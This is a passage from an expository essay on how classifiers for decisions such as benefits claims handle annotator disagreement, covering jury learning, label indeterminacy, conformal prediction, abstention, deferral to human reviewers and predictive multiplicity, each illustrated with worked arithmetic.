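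The 2023 test was part of Learning With Disagreements, a series of competitions for such systems. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams predicted the split of answers in one task and each annotator's own answer in the other. The table shows errors on the second task. For irony and inference, the error is the share of answers predicted wrongly. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which annotators rated on a scale, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

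| Judgment | Annotators | Lowest error | Error when always guessing the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply ironic? | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| How sarcastic is the reply? | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

On the dataset where the same four people had judged every item and explained their answers in writing, the best systems did far better than guessing. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the winning system barely improved on guessing, and no other team's improvement was statistically significant. A benefits office with a small, stable staff who write down their reasons looks more like the first dataset. But every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition provides no evidence about how the systems would handle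 a newly hired officer.

The three leading systems in the first task predicted individual answers and then combined them into a split. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, which gives a language model examples of an annotator's earlier answers and has it predict the next one. The organisers measured the distance between predicted and actual splits. They dropped cross-entropy because earlier research had found it counterintuitive. For example, a perfect prediction of the 6–4 claim still has a cross-entropy of 0.67.

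*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that these models predict annotators less accurately the more those annotators disagree with their colleagues, which is a more serious weakness for anyone who wants to preserve dissent. The amount of data on an annotator had no significant effect on accuracy. The model is therefore most likely to mispredict the answers of an officer with an unusual but defensible reading of "couple".

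### Choosing a jury

Someone still has to turn the predicted answers into one decision. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Patel and colleagues, leaves this choice to the person who sets up the classifier. Its example is a model that rates the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4. The user fills twelve jury seats by specifying characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit the specification, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. A comment counts as toxic if the median of these averages is at least 1.

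On new comments, jury learning's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Jury learning reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so people within a group clearly differ. The winning team in the Learning With Disagreements competition likewise found that an annotator's past answers helped a great deal, while demographic information hardly helped.

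Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. On average, the 16 juries they could analyse changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. The changed decisions tended to concern more divisive comments, on which two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. Whether the new decisions are more accurate depends on whose answers count as correct, which the moderators were choosing when they composed the juries.

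The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. A benefits claimant might learn that she would have won if two of the twelve seats had gone to different officers. This would be evidence that the result depended on who judged her claim, but not that the other officers read the rule correctly.

Whoever picks the jury has a lot of power, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object to it, as lawyers in the United States can object to the removal of a juror. They also warn that platforms could use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions.

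Choosing jurors by demographic group makes more sense for rating toxicity than for deciding benefit claims. A toxicity rating partly measures how people react to a comment, so there is a good case for giving more seats to the groups the comment targets. Benefits officers should all be applying the same statute, so an office could hardly justify choosing them by race or politics. It might instead favour officers whose decisions tribunals had upheld. Even then, simulated jurors cannot hear the claimant or persuade one another, so her explanation can affect the result only if it is already in the data.

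### Outcomes that a higher court might have changed

The official label can be doubtful even when all the judges agreed, because a higher court might have ruled differently. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, call a label indeterminate when an intervention has made the outcome to be predicted unknowable. They took the idea from *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), which studies predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody can find out whether she would have recovered. Similarly, when nobody appeals a case, nobody can find out how a higher court would have ruled.

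Steging and Zbiegień wanted to predict how the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights would decide cases on the right to a fair trial. A Chamber of seven judges decides most of these cases, but the Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges, makes the final decision in those that reach it. The researchers therefore treated the 191 Grand Chamber judgments as correct and the 5,902 Chamber judgments as indeterminate. They then tried nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, including keeping the Chamber's answer, dropping the cases, using the judges' vote share, counting any vote for a violation as a violation, and keeping only unanimous cases.

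The choice had a large effect on some predictions. For one case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when a single judge's vote was enough for the label "violation", and 0.02 when the models learned only from unanimous Chamber cases. Steging and Zbiegień found no clear reason for the difference in the facts of the case. An applicant who saw only one of these numbers would not know that it depended on a labelling convention.

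The experiment does not identify the best convention. On the 34 Grand Chamber cases in the test set, models that kept the Chamber's answers did no better than chance, scoring −5 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 100. Models trained only on Grand Chamber judgments, with extra weight on those that resembled Chamber cases, scored 23, but that score varied widely across training sets, with a standard deviation of 17.

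Some of the differences may also come from unstable training. One method gives the model seven copies of a case, each with one judge's vote and a weight of one seventh, while another uses a single copy with the average vote. The two methods produce the same total penalty under cross-entropy, yet their average scores on Grand Chamber cases were −6 and 2. So not every gap between the methods reflects a difference in what the labels contain, though this does not undermine the warning about labels.

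Steging and Zbiegień distinguish label indeterminacy from legal indeterminacy, the view that legal rules often fail to determine a single answer. An appeal would have resolved the uncertainty about how the Grand Chamber would have ruled. If the law supports two rulings, an appeal decides which one stands, but the other may have been just as reasonable.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

On the claim that split the officers 6–4, no model can agree with a randomly chosen officer more than 60% of the time, which it does by always giving the majority's answer. A model that chose answers at random in the same proportions as the officers would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Over many claims, the highest possible agreement rate is the average share of officers in the majority.

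This changes how much accuracy an office appears to lose by giving claimants the benefit of the doubt. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, suppose the scores of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.55 are the shares of officers who would say "couple". A threshold of 0.5 then gives the majority's answer in every claim. With a threshold of 0.6, the 200 doubtful households, which score 0.55, keep the single rate.

| Threshold | Accuracy against majority labels | Agreement with a randomly chosen officer |
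|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 85% |

The lenient threshold lowers the classifier's score against majority labels by 20 percentage points. It lowers the score against the officers' own decisions by two points, because almost half of the officers would have decided the doubtful claims leniently. The perfect score in the first row shows only that the classifier follows the convention of siding with the majority.

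Real datasets show a similar gap. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once labels from annotators who disagreed with the majority were counted. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

If every claim has a right answer, as on Dworkin's view, a model could decide every claim correctly and still disagree with officers whenever they make mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses the assumption that right answers exist to put an upper limit on the accuracy of human judges. If one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right, the annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's agreement with herself. Officers whose average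 agreement is 81%, for example, can be right at most 90% of the time on average. They could be right much less often, since they may share mistakes. On Hart's view, some borderline claims have no correct answer before someone decides them, so the limit does not apply to those claims.

### Telling dissent from error and prejudice

Keeping every answer also keeps mistakes. An officer may have clicked the wrong box or misread a bank statement, and it makes no sense to treat that error as a view of the law.

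In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a way to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement. Four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one answer and wrote a sentence to explain each choice. At least a month later, they saw all the answers and explanations for each pair, including their own, with the names removed, and marked which ones made sense. An answer counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

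In one pair, the first sentence said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected her own explanation, because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of her colleagues still accepted the explanation.

By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct answers were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 valid answers each. Both sides of the objection are therefore partly right, because a good deal of the disagreement was error but much of it remained after people reconsidered.

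Prejudice is harder to detect this way. An officer who assumes that any man and woman sharing a flat must be lovers will probably stand by her answer a month later. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, which raised agreement to 0.69. Other officers might reject the prejudiced officer's answer, but they might equally reject the answer of the one officer who asked whether the couple rule was ever meant for a woman looking after her disabled cousin. This version brings back majority voting, and the majority can be prejudiced too. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority labels typically favour a Western, White and male perspective.

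The written explanations offer a better test, because a lawyer can check whether the statute allows each reason. The lawyer would reject "they are a man and a woman" and accept "they share a bed but keep separate money", whichever answer it supported. This check can't be neutral between readings of the rule, but under it the office must defend each exclusion on legal grounds instead of by counting votes.

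Some patterns of disagreement also suggest that the rule is open. Xu and colleagues expected careless errors to be rare in judges' votes. In cases about inhuman treatment, they found that judges were more divided when the applicant was vulnerable, a term the Convention doesn't define. Hart's account would predict this when a general word is applied to a borderline case, although the judges' political and cultural backgrounds may also have contributed.

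This careful labelling took each of the four annotators about 26 hours in the first round and 15 in the second, or nearly 20 minutes of combined work per pair of sentences. A benefits office could skip much of the second round by reviewing only the claims its officers disagreed on. But it would then miss claims they all decided the same way because they shared an assumption that a court would reject.

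## Reporting uncertainty, abstaining and deferring

Soft labels give the office a score that reflects its officers' disagreement, but a household at 0.55 still gets the same cut as one at 0.95. To treat the two differently, the office could tell people how uncertain the score is, list more than one possible answer, or have a person decide doubtful claims.

### What a calibrated score leaves out

Calibration, the agreement between scores and frequencies, is a weak requirement by itself. About 330 of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example carry the label "couple", so a model that gave every household a score of 0.33 would be calibrated, but it would treat everyone as single and get all 330 of those claims wrong. Errors can also cancel out between groups. Suppose half of the 200 households at 0.55 are students and half are pensioners, and officers chose "couple" for 30% of the students and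 80% of the pensioners. The score is then correct for the 200 households together but badly wrong for both halves. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that algorithms can calibrate scores within many overlapping groups at once, but need too much data to be practical when there are many possible answers.

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Before the Clinic* (2025) attributes aleatoric uncertainty in medical AI to noise in the data or the complexity of the patient, and epistemic uncertainty to the model's limits, such as having too few similar patients to learn from. More records of the same kind reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

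When an office has few records, chance can determine what a household is paid. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, point out that the labels in a dataset are a single random draw, and that another draw would have produced a different model. If the office holds 100 old claims of a certain type, each with a 55% chance of being labelled "couple", the expected number of "couple" labels is 55, with a standard deviation of about 5. There is roughly a 13% chance that fewer than 50 claims would get the label, in which case the fitted score would fall below 0.5 and all 200 new households of that type would keep the single rate. With 10,000 old claims, this would almost never happen.

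George and colleagues call the variance of a person's score across such redraws "regret". An office has only one set of past outcomes, so the researchers estimate regret by simulation. They fit a model, use its scores as probabilities to draw new labels at random, and refit the model on those labels. They repeat this many times and measure how much each person's score varies. Scores near 0.5 tend to vary more, as do the scores of people who resemble few others in the data. The office could abstain on the claims with the highest regret or collect more labels for them. The estimate assumes the fitted model's scores are the true probabilities, so a model that gave only scores of 0 and 1 would have an estimated regret of zero, however inaccurate it was.

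Flawed data and modellers' choices add uncertainty. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) finds that uncertainty about one patient's risk is often considerably larger than a 95% confidence interval suggests, even for a model that separates high-risk from low-risk patients well.

### One score, different causes

Even with unlimited old claims, the score for the middle group would stay at 0.55. Under the standard division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, all the uncertainty that remains is classed as aleatoric, so the label doesn't show whether a fact is missing or a rule is disputed.

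Suppose two benefits offices each have 200 old claims from pairs of people, and the recorded variables are identical across all the claims. In the first office, the form didn't ask whether the pair shared a bedroom. Officers found out by talking to the claimants, and wrote "couple" for the 110 pairs who did and "not a couple" for the other 90. In the second office, all 200 pairs pooled their money, none had a romantic relationship, and every officer knew this. Officers who thought the rule was about money wrote "couple" on 110 claims, and those who thought it was about romance wrote "not a couple" on the other 90.

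Both offices now hold the same 200 rows with the same labels, so both models give a score of 0.55, and no method that uses only these rows can distinguish the offices.

The two offices need different remedies. If the office with the missing fact adds a question about bedrooms to its form, the 200 claims separate into 110 with a score near 1 and 90 with a score near 0, and the model's 90 errors disappear. More questions would not remove any errors at the office with the disputed rule, but collecting several officers' answers to the same file would reveal the dispute.

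*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes a related distinction between vacuity, which is a lack of evidence, and dissonance, which arises from conflicting evidence. It suggests that clinicians may find this distinction easier to interpret than the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A disputed rule needs a further category because the evidence in the second office doesn't conflict.

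A letter that says "55% likely to be a couple" therefore leaves the claimant unsure how to respond. If the office told her it didn't know about the bedrooms, she could supply the fact. If it told her its officers interpret the rule in two ways, she could argue for one reading. Experts may not make much use of a bare number either. In a small study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses.

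### Conformal prediction

The office could return every plausible answer instead of attaching a number to one. Conformal prediction builds such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the true answer with a stated frequency. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits it to Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators in the 1990s. The method works with any existing classifier, including one whose scores are poorly calibrated.

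In the common "split" version, the office sets aside n old claims that it did not use for training and chooses an acceptable error rate α. It then follows three steps.

1. For each of the n claims, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true answer from 1. The result, called the nonconformity, is large when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the n results and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up.
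3. For a new claim, subtract each possible answer's probability from 1, and include the answer in the set if the result is no larger than the cut-off.

Suppose the office sets aside nine claims, and the model gave their true answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.22. The nonconformities run from 0.03 to 0.78. With α = 0.2, the office computes 10 × 0.8 = 8 and takes the eighth smallest nonconformity, 0.60. Its sets then include every answer with a probability of at least 0.40. A household with a 0.95 probability of being a couple gets the set {couple}, and one with a probability of 0.55 gets {couple, not a couple}.

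The method guarantees that

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the old claims and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The reason is a matter of counting. Put the new claim's nonconformity, computed for its true answer, together with the nine old ones. If all ten are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. Whenever it is, at most seven of the old values lie below it, so it can't exceed the eighth smallest old value, which is the cut-off. The true answer is then in the set.

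Exchangeability fails if circumstances change. If rents rise and more separated couples keep sharing a flat, the new claims will differ from the old ones, and the guarantee will no longer hold. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that reweight old cases or adjust the cut-off as errors are found, but these require knowing something about the change or learning the true answers quickly.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration samples. With samples of nine claims, about 12% will produce a cut-off that covers fewer than 65% of later claims. If the office wanted 95% coverage from nine claims, it would need the tenth smallest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the method would have to return every possible answer for everybody. The office needs at least 19 claims before a 95% set can exclude any answer.

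The most important limit for an individual household is that coverage is an average over people. The table shows the method applied to the 1,000 claims, calibrated on 1,000 old claims with the same mix of scores and labels.

| Coverage requested | Set for a household at 0.55 | Coverage among the 800 clear claims | Coverage among the 200 borderline claims | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
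| 80% | couple | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| 90% | couple, not a couple | 95% | 100% | 96% |

In the first row, the office keeps its promise of 80% coverage, but it gives each borderline household a single answer that is wrong 45% of the time. A household that read "80% coverage" on its letter would naturally assume the figure applied to its own case. Hullman and colleagues report that applied researchers sometimes make the same mistake, describing the sets as personalised. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. The office can guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance if it calibrates each group separately, but this takes more data.

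Prediction sets also depend on the labels, because the "true answer" is whatever the office recorded. The woman who looks after her cousin still gets {couple} if past officers would all have said so. A set with two answers doesn't prove that both are defensible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares prediction sets with the answers several experts gave for the same image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too.

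### Trials of prediction sets

A payment system needs one answer, so a person usually has to choose from the set. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial of this arrangement with 450 people and three tasks. Participants had to recognise objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identify emotions in Reddit comments, or classify names in sentences. Some worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set with the same coverage.

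People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given sets fixed at three answers. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given the fixed sets. In a follow-up, a less efficient method raised the average set size from 2.49 answers to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

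The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, so the gain in accuracy seems to come largely from cases in which the set showed people that there was little to decide. The model alone labelled 67% of the comments correctly, and it also classified names more accurately than the assisted participants did. An office that cared only about matching labels might conclude that it should use the model without a person.

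*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result from 600 participants. On easy, ordinary images, people shown prediction sets did no better than people shown the model's top answer or its top ten, and sometimes did worse. The sets gave some advantage on images the researchers had corrupted with effects such as blur, frost or snow, for which the model's usual confidence was misleading. Part of the difference between the two trials may be due to Zhang and colleagues displaying a probability beside each of the top answers, which the fixed lists in the other trial lacked.

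Officials' discretion depends on whether they can choose an answer outside the prediction set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested how this choice affects accuracy, using 194,407 judgments about images from 2,751 people. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Participants using a strict version of the system had to choose from the set, while those using a lenient version could select "Other" and give a different answer. The strict version produced higher accuracy at every competitive setting of α.

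However, if the set omits the true answer, a strict system forces an error on a person who would have chosen correctly on her own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how to keep the frequency of such cases below a chosen limit, and find that doing so trades off against accuracy. Their method counts a case as harmful only if the person would have given the recorded answer. In the benefits office, a caseworker who saw the set {couple} could not decide that the rule was never meant for the carer, and the method would count no harm because the recorded answer is also "couple".

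Prediction sets can also help some groups more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 people. In one task, participants judged emotions from voice recordings. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for female speakers and 36% for male speakers. When the researchers calibrated the sets separately so that both groups had equal coverage, the increases were 43% for female speakers and 12% for male speakers. Equal coverage required larger sets for the group that was harder for the model to classify, and larger sets are less useful to the person choosing. The same pattern appeared in the other two tasks, although some differences for individual groups were not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes across groups rather than coverage.

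### Chow's rule for abstaining

A set containing both answers comes close to a refusal to decide. Abstention makes the refusal explicit, and C. K. Chow worked out when it pays, in papers from 1957 and 1970. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If the model's top probability is p, deciding has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore decide only if 1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently

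p ≥ 1 − c

At c = 0.2, for example, the classifier decides only if its top probability is at least 0.8. It would decide the 800 claims with scores of 0.05 or 0.95, since its top probability is 0.95 for both, and abstain on the 200 claims at 0.55. Any c from 0.05 up to 0.45 gives the same division. Above 0.45, abstaining carries a larger total penalty than the errors it prevents, so the classifier should decide every claim.

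The classifier makes 40 errors on the 800 claims it decides, so its accuracy is 95%. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides, is 80%. Accuracy rises from 87% to 95% only because the classifier leaves out the hard claims, and the other 800 claimants get the same letters as before.

The rule also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose a wrongful payment has a loss of 1 and a wrongful cut has a loss of 2. If the probability that a household should be cut is 0.55, the expected loss is 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 from cutting it and 0.55 from not cutting it. The office should then abstain if the loss from abstaining is less than 0.55.

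### Passing the claim to a person

When a model abstains and a reviewer decides the claim instead, the office needs to know how accurate the reviewer is as well as how uncertain the model is. Under the deferral rule, the system passes a case to the reviewer if she is more likely to be right than the model. This rule and Chow's rule can give different results. If the model's top probability is 0.70 and reviewers get such claims right 60% of the time, Chow's rule with c = 0.2 withholds the decision, while the deferral rule leaves it to the model.

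Methods for learning to defer use records of the reviewers' past decisions to estimate how accurate they are on different kinds of cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, and notes that some later methods add a deferral rule to an already trained model.

In the benefits office, the classifier makes 90 errors on the borderline claims. Reviewers who are right 70% of the time make 60, so total errors fall from 130 to 100 and accuracy rises to 90%. Reviewers who are right half the time make 100 errors, which raises the total to 140 and lowers accuracy to 86%, worse than without review. Review improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more than 55% of the time, which is the model's own accuracy on these claims.

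Whether reviewers can beat 55% depends on why the score is 0.55. Hullman and colleagues explain that a model's scores can be calibrated for the variables it uses and still mislead someone with more information. A reviewer who interviews the claimant and learns about the bedrooms can be right 70% of the time or more, unless she trusts the score over what she has heard.

If the cause is a disputed rule, she has nothing more to find out. She can match at most 55% of the labels, for the same reason that no model could agree with the officers more than 60% of the time on the claim they split 6–4. If she and her colleagues divide between the readings as the earlier officers did, they will match 50.5%, and the office's accuracy will fall to about 86%. They would then match the labels about as well as a coin flip, even if they had listened carefully to every claimant and given a sound legal reason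 for every decision.

The arithmetic also assumes that people decide withheld cases as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients who were short of breath, drawn from 45 real cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none. The clinicians had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, half of them saw all of the model's predictions, and the other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be harmful. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and made about 11% of the withheld predictions correct ones to imitate an imperfect system.

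On the conditions for which the model tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of this loss. But the clinicians then failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction gave no information about the patient. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

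Reviewers who were right 70% of the time in a trial without the classifier may not do as well on the claims it passes to them. An office would have to measure their accuracy with the deferral message on the screen, and count wrongful cuts and wrongful payments separately. Reviewers might also behave differently in real agencies.

### Who gets an abstention

Letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is low helps only if its low-confidence predictions are more often wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading cues. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment.

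Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The group with the lowest accuracy often gained little, and its accuracy fell when the task was classifying hair colour in photographs. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy rose for every group when the model decided only half of the cases. It rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

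Abstaining can make a model less accurate for a group on the claims it still decides. In an invented example, none of 40 carers is part of a couple, but the model gives 20 of them a score of 0.95 for being in one because they share a home and an account with the person they look after. It gives the other 20 a score of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies only the second 20 correctly, for an accuracy of 50%. If it abstains on every claim with a top probability below 0.8, it passes those 20 to a reviewer and decides only the first 20, all wrongly. Its accuracy on the carers' claims it decides falls to zero, and no reviewer sees the claims of the carers with the strongest grounds for complaint.

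Jones and colleagues found that abstention raised accuracy for every group when they first trained the models to perform similarly well across groups. That training requires data on group membership, and somebody has to think of the groups beforehand. An office could use other triggers besides low confidence, such as high regret or disagreement between equally accurate models. It could also let claimants ask for a reviewer, which would reach the carers at 0.95 whom no measure of confidence identifies.

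### Limited reviewer time

Real reviewers cannot handle an unlimited number of claims at constant accuracy, although the arithmetic assumes they can. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) observes that most work on deferral considers one model and one human and learns the deferral rule from past data. Recent papers add workload limits, but most still learn the rule offline, before the system is in use.

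Several papers from 2026 try to adapt the rule to changing conditions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* bases each choice on the case and on how much work the human has already done, since accuracy varies with accumulated workload. It also sets lower and upper limits on that workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* updates its rule as it runs, and includes a test in which an expert drifts between perfect accuracy and random guessing. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, cases wait in a queue, so the downside of deferring another depends on how many are already there. The method accounts for both the delay and the cost of the review. The delay matters to a household that gets no payment until someone reaches its file.

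The table shows how reviewer time changes the result for the 1,000 claims, assuming tired or hurried reviewers are right 60% of the time instead of 70%.

| Who decides the 200 borderline claims | Errors on those claims | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 90 | 130 | 87% |
| Reviewers, with enough time | 60 | 100 | 90% |
| Reviewers, in a hurry | 80 | 120 | 88% |
| Reviewers with enough time for 100, the classifier for the rest | 75 | 115 | 88.5% |

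Careful review of half the claims is slightly more accurate than hurried review of all of them. But the office then has to choose which households get a review, and a rule that maximises accuracy selects the claims where reviewers improve most on the model.

This works against people whose claims turn on a disputed reading. Suppose 100 of the 200 borderline claims lack a fact that an interview would reveal, and reviewers get 90% of these right. The other 100 involve the disputed rule, and reviewers match half of the labels. Their average is 70%, as before. If reviewers hear all 200 claims, they make 60 errors, and the office's overall accuracy is 90%. If they hear only the claims with missing facts and the classifier decides the disputed ones, reviewers make 10 errors and the classifier makes 45, and overall accuracy is 90.5%. A system that learned to defer from these labels would therefore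 keep the disputed claims away from reviewers even if they had time to hear everyone, because hearing those 100 households would lower the office's measured accuracy by half a percentage point.

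## Equally accurate models and the use of lotteries

The office could also look for doubtful claims by fitting several models to the same old claims and checking where they disagree. Some of these models will be about as accurate as the one in use but will decide some households' claims differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. If a household loses money under one model but would have kept it under an equally accurate one, the office can't defend the result by citing the model's accuracy.

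Two models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many cases, as an old model and its update can. If each makes 130 errors on the 1,000 claims, they could agree on every household or disagree on as many as 260.

### Where rival models come from

The set of all models with near-equal accuracy is known as the Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, define it for a chosen family of models as

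R = {h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

where L(h) is the share of cases that model h gets wrong, h* is the most accurate model in the family, and ε is a tolerance, such as one percentage point. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

Developers can rarely list every equally accurate model, so they sample from the set by varying how they train. The smallest change is to the random seed, a number that determines such things as a model's starting weights. Changing the data, for example by redrawing labels, also produces alternative models, and George and colleagues note that this happens even when the fitting procedure has no randomness of its own. Different design choices, such as which variables to include, produce more alternatives.

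The source of the disagreement matters to a claimant. If one model uses only financial variables and another also uses facts about the relationship, they may reflect two readings of "couple", and she can argue for one of them. If the models differ only in their random seeds, she has no reading to defend, and the disagreement shows only that her result was partly luck. Agreement between models doesn't show that the rule is clear either, because nearly all models fitted to enough old claims would give the households at 0.55 the same answer.

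### Measuring disagreement

For one person, Singh and Castillo use self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random from a pool give her the same answer. If r of K models answer "couple", it equals

[r(r − 1) + (K − r)(K − r − 1)] / [K(K − 1)]

When ten models split 7–3, 53% of the pairs agree. An even split still gives 44%, because many pairs agree by chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) rescales a similar measure to run from 0 for the greatest possible disagreement to 1 for unanimity.

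The measure for a population is the average over everyone in it. Singh and Castillo prove that this average cannot fall below

1 − 2[μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)]

where μ is the average number of models that misclassify a case and δ is the fractional part of μ. The proof counts pairs. If r models misclassify a claim, r(K − r) pairs disagree about it, and the total is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the claims. For ten models that are each wrong on 13% of claims, μ is 1.3. In the worst case, one model errs on 70% of the claims and two err on the other 30%, so 9 or 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, and average agreement is 75%.

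Real models usually agree more than this because they tend to err on the same cases. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each one errs, provided the models' votes are calibrated as a group. At 87% accuracy, that would mean about 130 contested claims, half the maximum of 260.

### How common the problem is

Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models, in pools of 50, on five kinds of medical images. The models in each pool differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of images on which at least one model gave a different answer from the others ranged from 1.2% in a pool that classified blood cells to 50% in a pool that classified breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound models had only 546 training images, compared with almost 12,000 for the blood cell models.

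Whether the models were "equally valid" depends on the statistical test. In one ultrasound pool, the researchers' main test, which they acknowledge is conservative, could not distinguish a model with a 9.6% error rate from one with a 21% error rate, because there were only 156 test images. A second test, which compares two models case by case, distinguished the best model from most of the others in several pools. An office that treated every statistically indistinguishable model as equally good might therefore include some that are clearly worse.

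More accurate models disagreed less. On two datasets, a larger network raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by about 10 points on one dataset and 13 on the other. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, but about 5% of cases switched between unanimous and contested. An upgrade can therefore change which patients get an arbitrary answer without improving accuracy.

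Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in criminal justice. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a person will return to prison. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built simple scoring models that add up whole-number points, and kept 78 with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two models drawn at random agreed 91% of the time. The lower bound on this agreement rate is about 54% for models that are wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of similar models in the study. The 78 models agreed this often even though they used quite different points, so different scoring rules need not lead to different decisions.

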